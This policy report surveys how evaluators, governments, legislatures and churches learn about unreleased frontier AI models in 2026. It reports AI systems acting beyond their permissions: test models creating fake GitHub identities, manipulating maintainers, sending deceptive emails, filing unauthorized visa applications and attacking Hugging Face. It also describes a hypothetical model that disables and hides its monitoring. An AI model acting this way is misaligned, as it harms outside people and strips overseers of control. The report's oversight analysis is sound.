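An evaluator is in a stronger position if the company can't easily replace it, and Anthropic has few alternatives to METR. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand frontier models, know how tests of them go wrong, and hold no shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and in October it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. But the shortage of qualified evaluators also limits how much anyone can examine. In the ten weeks before the November assessment,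 METR also published a test of Claude Opus 5.5, the October review, and a study of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and its president gave written testimony to the US Senate.

Evaluators can face suspicion for knowing too many people in the AI industry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

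Companies have reason to be cautious about giving more evaluators access. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Even a completely independent evaluator would face the problem that Cotra (2026) raised in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. In her view, the field can't develop proper standards if it has to rely on evaluators' private judgment. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's own analysis supports her view. Two competent teams could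 reach quite different conclusions from the same scores, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else can see the evidence.

### What outsiders would not otherwise know

Without METR, the public would still have had some warning. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. Cotra adds that the company wrote in its filing for the stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. But both statements came from Anthropic, and neither included the scores of a series of unreleased models.

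Those scores showed both the continuing acceleration and the gap between internal and public models, and they are probably the most useful information METR made public. METR also published several reasons to doubt its own headline figure, including the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the disagreement within its team and the researcher who credited hiring. A company making the same case for itself would have had little reason to mention them.

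Less careful summaries omitted some of these doubts. AP's (2026) one-sentence summary was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out that the finding covered only well-specified tasks, and much of a company's research is open-ended and harder to grade.

Cotra thinks the assessment is the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She may favor her colleagues' work, but people with no stake in METR also changed their minds, and many of them now expect powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wants Congress to see the full version.

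This bargain has so far produced a detailed public estimate for only one company. By early November METR had published no comparable assessment of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and xAI and the Chinese companies did not take part in its pilot. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would presumably again cover only the companies that agreed to participate.

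## How much do governments see?

METR can study a company's internal models only when the company invites it. The same is largely true of government testers. CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK have security clearances and state backing, but companies share their models with them voluntarily.

### What the official testers receive

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called them the first of their kind. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).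 The five companies do not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the number down, so outsiders can't tell how many were long studies of new models and how many were quick checks of products already on sale. The announcement also sets no minimum time for testing before a release.

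Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help build a weapon may still be able to, and a tester who gets only refusals can't tell what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

UK AISI also tests models without some of their safeguards. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off key filters against hacking. The models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real programs, and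 sent deceptive emails. UK AISI published what happened, even though it reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on the models.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings too. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from releasing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that CAISI would probably keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

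Members of both parties objected after CAISI stopped publishing research on frontier AI models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking that CAISI resume publishing, and argued that its research helps American companies compete (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026; Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had stopped publishing about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A promise to protect American companies' secrets could explain why CAISI was silent about their unreleased models, but not why it was silent about models from China.

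CAISI still publishes guidance on methods. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Outsiders can therefore read CAISI's advice on testing models, but not the results of its own tests.

### The 30-day review

The US arrangement for early access comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

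A company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license for new models.

The length of the review was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

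Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company's partners began on April 7. If the order had already applied, a 30-day review before the partners' start date could have begun on March 8, 12 days after staff started using the model. A 14-day review would have begun on March 24, after four weeks of internal use. A 90-day window would have opened on January 7, so the government could have had the model as early as the staff did.

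These are maximum periods counted back from a release date, which a model kept for internal use only doesn't have. Nolan says officials reportedly asked companies for models that were nearly ready to launch, not early versions. The government would then see a product shortly before others do, but perhaps little of what the company had been doing with it.

A government order that same month made the word "voluntary" less reassuring to companies. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic suspended access for every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI.

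About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, which Axios described as the first such request before a launch (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). RUSI points out that a government can also require what it has so far requested, and companies presumably know this when they decide whether to submit their next model.

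### Who has read the framework?

The order left the details to a framework, which officials completed on August 1. They still had not released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On August 4 they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself.

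Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the framework's details, so even US allies would have to guess at them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and developers of open-source models had mostly not seen the framework by September. Semafor found concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

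Outsiders know about the framework's contents from anonymous sources. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but Nolan's source said it defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies would review the models in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The framework seems to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

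According to one reported line, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which would seriously hinder a company that uses its newest model for research. But the line could also refer to government employees. The full document would probably resolve the ambiguity.

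The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Fortune (2026) mentions national security and a wish to avoid comments from outside experts as possible reasons. There is a good case for hiding the tests, because a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the order calls only for the benchmarking to be classified, not the timetable, the confidentiality terms or who makes the decisions, and publishing those would not help developers game the tests.

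Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the Trump administration's AI testing framework "baffling". In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. That month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, reached an agreement with the administration. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

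### The request to keep models from Britain

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on September 25.

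The US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official gave another reason, "because they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI and limited it to US organizations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access as quickly as possible.

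Soon after the policy became public, the *Telegraph* reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed it and that companies could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times also carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but neither the administration nor the two companies had responded to requests for comment.

A government that learns of a powerful hacking tool has reason to repair its own systems before more people get the tool. But Britain is an odd country to exclude. It is a close ally, CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, and UK AISI has by far the larger staff. While the models stayed in the US, UK AISI could not examine them, even though it was better equipped to do so than CAISI.

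### One discovery, from the companies to the public

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer, post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The findings probably prompted that advice, since the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards.

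The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptographic discovery. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI told everyone else on December 5, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026).

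| Who | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | During tests of unreleased models | The weaknesses and the methods for finding them |
| US government | Before the public, and probably by December 2 | Enough to warn its most sensitive networks. How much it knows about the methods is not public |
| British government | After the US government | Enough to confirm that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use |
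| Other governments | Not known | At least the public statement |
| The public | December 5, 2026 | That weaknesses exist, that they pose no immediate threat, and that the newer standards are safe, but no algorithms or methods |

This sequence is sensible for a dangerous secret because defenders need time to make repairs. The companies also gave outsiders some evidence of sincerity by bringing forward their own adoption of the new standards to the first half of 2027.

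The US government got its early warning because the companies chose to give it. An agency with only public models could not have repeated the work. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may be able to, so a government that was not briefed may have less time to prepare than it thinks.

Members of the public had to guess how much the news affected them. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. Bitcoin relies on a different kind of cryptography, so this gives its owners little reassurance.

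### Agencies, legislatures and smaller states

Knowledge is also uneven within the US government. KEYT reported that companies were unsure in June which agency was in charge, because the White House had made the request about GPT-5.6 and the Commerce Department had issued the order about Fable. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

By October the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own management, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISI had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*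 still describes the agency's agreements with companies as voluntary.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that some critics fear CAISI will alter or mute its findings if it answers to the White House, while others think it will gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, so the president's advisers might learn of a dangerous model sooner and the public might hear less about it.

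The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps operators of hospitals, banks and utilities. The June order gave it a part in designing the review of new models. But Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the White House's new AI task force. If the task force learns of a threat first, CISA, which local utilities turn to for help, may hear of it late.

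Congress has had to ask for basic information. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The White House briefed the AI companies on its framework the next day, so they knew more about the government's rules than the senators did. Representative Lori Trahan, who has sponsored a bill on the subject, told Nolan's readers that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

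Other countries depend partly on decisions made in Washington. The June order against Anthropic showed that allied users could lose a frontier model overnight. European leaders met Trump and Dario Amodei at the G7 summit soon afterwards, but RUSI writes that they did not discuss the order. The European Union has published legal powers to demand information about models and evaluate them, but companies are reluctant to give its AI Office access because it is a regulator.

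Poorer and smaller states have less to bargain with. RUSI expects many to rely more on open-weight models, often Chinese ones, and on regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. A government can test a downloaded model for as long as it likes without anyone's permission. But it still learns little about the best models inside American companies, which are months ahead of anything it can download.

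### What access does not solve

CAISI receives $10 million a year. METR secured commitments of about seven times that amount in six months. Britain has most of the money for official testing, although the companies are in the US. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, with more than three times the staff.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. A testing organization needs experienced people to recognize surprising results, and frequent leadership changes make them harder to recruit.

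Even a better-funded tester may not understand what it sees. After the July incident, UK AISI's researchers could not fully explain why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. The institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring, which suggests it had underestimated the models.

Pre-release tests also have limits that even full access would not remove. RUSI notes that, by the companies' own account, many of their evaluations are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and that results depend heavily on the tools built around the model. A skilled hacker who spends months building such tools may get much more from a model than a government team can in 30 days.

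Secrecy rules limit who can use the results of classified tests. If the NSA finds that a model is dangerous, it can warn other agencies, but a hospital may get only general advice to update its systems. Independent experts cannot check these tests for mistakes. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety testing, where government researchers crash cars into walls, analyze the data and share it with the public.

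Governments also depend on companies to report what happens outside official tests. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. It apparently learned of this unauthorized use of its form from Anthropic, up to five months later. Some of the delay may have occurred because Anthropic itself had not noticed.

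The White House task force responded the next day by declaring that companies must report and fix such incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) identifies this as the task force's first action. The task force named no penalty for companies that fail to comply. Even under a strict rule, a government couldn't easily punish a company for hiding an incident that nobody else had detected.

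Giving testers more power may help less than expected, because companies may voluntarily share less with a body that can fine them. CAISI gets models partly because it is not a regulator, while the EU's AI Office has trouble getting access because of its regulatory role. A body with the power to fine would have to use its legal powers to get the information that companies no longer volunteer.

### Do governments already know enough?

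The US government, at least, arguably sees enough to judge whether a model is too good at hacking, which does not require knowing how the company trained it. CAISI has tested unreleased models without their safeguards, and the NSA can compare new models on classified tests. Officials learned of the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did and had time to warn the operators of sensitive networks. Before GPT-5.6 launched, they also knew enough about it to ask for a limited release.

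Companies also have a commercial reason to keep officials informed. RUSI points out that giving the government early access can help a company win contracts, and that a reputation as a trusted partner is valuable in itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the larger danger is that the administration is building a "de facto licensing regime" in private. In his view, more access would mostly give officials more control over who may sell what.

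The comparison to a food inspector fails for facts about conduct. The visa applications came from a model still in testing, and a review of nearly finished models would probably have missed them. Also, the order's classified tests measure hacking ability, so a company could reach a dangerous speed of AI research with a model that never triggered a review.

The government's record on products is also mixed. It restricted Fable 5 three days after launch, in a dispute over a possible way to bypass the model's safeguards. If officials had known enough, they could have raised the problem before customers had the model. But the review framework did not exist yet, and the release of GPT-5.6 went differently.

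Thierer's worry about arbitrary control supports publishing the rules rather than limiting what governments know about the models. The case for the status quo is also almost entirely about one country's executive branch. Britain could lose early access because of a request from the White House, and senators had to write a letter to ask what the policy was. The Latin American governments behind Latam-GPT have no comparable access to any frontier company.

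## What does the law require companies to disclose?

Governments usually see unreleased AI models only when companies choose to show them. Three laws require some disclosure: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the other two are already in force. Under all three, outsiders learn much more about released models than about unreleased ones.

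### The three laws compared

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the reporting duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

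A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

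New York's law is now nearly a copy of California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The technology industry had pressed for a weaker law, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that replaced most of the text with California's wording. The amended version, published by the New York State Senate, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations than California's law does. It also requires large developers to register with the state and lets the regulator add reporting requirements later.

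The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

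| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force for general-purpose models |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
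| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Reports on internal use | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Disputed |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
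| What becomes public | Safety framework, a report on each released model, yearly anonymized incident totals | The same, plus a list of registered developers | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to limit risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

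A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could start imposing such fines on providers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

The two states define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal an unreleased model without the company having to tell either state. An incident that harms nobody is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in this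 way. By contrast, the EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured.

### Has Washington overridden the states?

President Trump's administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national standard to Congress, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) confirmed on November 29 that none of these was a statute. SB 53 therefore still applies, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule.

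The pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits it faced from xAI and the Justice Department. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that other states were continuing to pass AI rules.

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

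Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so her proposal now has a better chance of passing.

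No federal statute requires these disclosures in the meantime. Federal testing is voluntary, and the White House task force told companies in October to report incidents but named no penalty for failing to do so.

### Duties that begin at release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, traces the main weakness of these laws to product regulation, in which a company develops something, tests it and then sells it. Regulators can use the sale as a checkpoint, but a model that stays inside the company may never reach that point, even if hundreds of employees come to depend on it.

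SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company gave it to partners and the law required a report. Anthropic had not released the three stronger models by early December, so the law had not required reports on them.

Both state laws require a company's safety framework to explain how it manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also describe how it reviews those risks before using a model "extensively" internally. Neither law defines "extensively", so the company largely decides when a trial has become extensive use.

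The company also decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through February, with further training and access to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, none of them triggers a disclosure. The next quarterly report may mention the result, but only in summary. The state doesn't get the test data and has no independent way to check the company's account.

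Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption would probably have protected Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, since the company's private estimate of the speedup was also slightly below twofold.

In January 2025, before any of these duties applied, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gave three reasons why waiting for release is risky. Someone could steal the model, which a test scheduled for launch day would not prevent. Employees could misuse it, perhaps for ideological reasons, without anyone outside the company knowing that it exists. Or the model could pursue unintended goals, sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers while staff rely on it.

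METR contrasted this with car crash tests, which work because a car mostly endangers people after its sale. But researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to secure them long before any product exists. Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can withdraw a product or stop using it internally, but someone could still steal the weights for as long as they exist.

Tests before release still prevent many harms, as METR acknowledged. Release is when the most people gain access to a model, and regulators can easily see it happen. But some of the danger arises before release, as Anthropic's unauthorized visa applications showed.

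### A hypothetical model that is never released

Suppose a company based in San Francisco, with offices in New York and Dublin, trains a model above all the thresholds. Its staff use the model from February 1 to May 31, 2027, mainly to write code and plan experiments for its successor. The company then retires the model without releasing it.

If the company reports at the end of each quarter, California's Office of Emergency Services would probably first receive information on March 31, in a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require the summary to name the model, give its test scores or describe its work. The next summary would arrive on June 30, a month after the company had retired the model. The company could also choose a longer schedule, as long as it was reasonable and the company notified the office in writing. If it reported every six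 months, the office might receive nothing until the model was out of use.

New York would know slightly more about the company. The company would have to register its name, addresses, major owners and contacts before developing or operating the model in the state. The law does not require it to list its models, though the regulator could ask for more. New York would otherwise get the same kind of summary at the same times, unless it agreed to a different schedule.

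It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office would learn anything about internal models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls the Act's application to them "an open question". The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union", which seems to include a coding tool used in Dublin. It covers a general-purpose model only once the company places it on the market. Under the Act's preamble, however, a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that writes code and runs experiments needs software and tools around it, so the company has almost certainly done this.

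The same preamble exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The company could argue that its model qualifies. The AI Office could reply that a model that helps design the company's next product is essential to that product. The Act also excludes systems built and used only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think commercial AI development should not qualify.

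If the Act does apply, the AI Office might learn about the model before either state does. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, so the notice could come during training. But Kwon and Casper expect the office to get mostly the company's general safety framework, because the code requires a detailed report only when a model goes on the market. The office could respond that, by the preamble's reasoning, this model is already on the market. If the Act doesn't apply, the office would learn nothing.

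Suppose that on April 10 the staff discover that the model has switched off part of its monitoring and hidden this from them. The company must tell New York by April 13 and California by April 25, but only if it decides that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The EU code's deadlines depend on serious harm or a serious security breach, so they might not apply.

The public would learn nothing about the model while the company was using it. If the company reported the April incident, the states' annual reports in January 2028 could include it in anonymized totals.

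### Trade secrets

Both state laws let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The full version would mainly be useful if the state's attorney general later sued. Nobody has to approve the redactions in advance. METR could at least tell readers how much the redactions had removed from its assessment of Anthropic, but neither law requires an independent reader to do the same for a safety framework.

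Neither California nor New York has to release incident reports or internal-use summaries under its public-records law. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may read the quarterly internal-use summaries. The state may pass incident reports to its legislature or the federal government, but the provision allowing this doesn't mention the summaries. New York's law explicitly lets the regulator share both. CAISI and Congress may therefore be more likely to hear about an internal model from New York than from California, where most of the companies are based.

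The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but most of the detailed information about a model's risks goes only to the AI Office. The Act also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Because the states depend on the companies' own summaries, an employee may be the only person who can reveal that a summary is wrong. SB 53 prohibits companies from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also protects these employees if they report a violation of SB 53 itself. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own safety framework, so safety staff can report such a breach without proving that a catastrophe is likely.

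If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to METR, other outside researchers or journalists. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October may have held jobs that qualify, but this protection would not cover anything they told outside safety groups. Engineers outside safety work have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

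The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act and sometimes protects people who go public, usually after the authorities have failed to act. It probably gives little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

### The case against broader duties

Companies object that broader reporting would cost too much and expose their secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that tests of complicated research tasks are expensive and hard to run reliably. They also note that if a company reported how it divides its computing power, rivals could learn that it had started a large training run months before release. If the reports showed a sudden shift toward internal research, competitors might speed up their own. Kwon and Casper add that an overly broad rule could burden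 harmless experiments along with risky uses.

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can share the sensitive details confidentially with regulators or trusted outsiders and publish only a summary, sometimes after a delay. They think the cost would be manageable because companies already run many of these tests for each release. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in other industries, such as banking, already handle confidential information. The revenue threshold also exempts small companies from most of the duties in the two states.

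Confidential reporting to government addresses the fear of publication well, but does less to address the fear of theft. An office that holds detailed reports on the strongest unreleased models is a target for spies, so it needs secure facilities and staff who understand the reports. California has given the job to an agency known mainly for handling disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The summaries it receives are probably too general to be worth stealing, which also means the state can't learn much from them.

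## How do churches learn about frontier AI?

None of these laws gives a church any right to information from an AI company, and few churches employ anyone who could test a model. But churches have moral authority and a very large audience. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed an open letter about AI to the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, as The New York Times reported in *At the Epicenter of A.I., Pope Leo's Warnings Are Dismissed* (2026). Churches expect their major teachings to last for generations, while AI models change within months, so a factual mistake in such a letter could still be taught long after the models it described had been replaced.

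Most of the public evidence about how churches and AI companies deal with each other concerns the Catholic Church and Anthropic.

### The Holy See's channels

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, learns about AI mainly by inviting people to talk. Since 2016 it has held the Minerva Dialogues, private conversations between church officials and technology executives. Participants have included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, according to the WIRED article *The Vatican's Man Inside Anthropic* (2026). Officials can learn how executives think at these meetings, but the executives decide what to mention.

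In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Signatories endorse principles such as transparency and accountability, but they don't have to report anything to the Vatican, which has no power to check whether they comply.

The Vatican also relies on personal contacts. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) describes Bishop Paul Tighe as an envoy to the technology industry. Catholics also advise AI companies. National Catholic Reporter notes that Anthropic has listed three Catholic thinkers, including a bishop, in its work on AI ethics.

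The newest channel is a commission on AI that Leo created in May 2026, the day after he signed his letter. It brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it, according to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026). It first met in June. A permanent body can compare different visitors' claims and notice when the facts change, which is hard to do in occasional meetings. But the Vatican has no equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI, and there is no public sign that the commission can test unreleased models.

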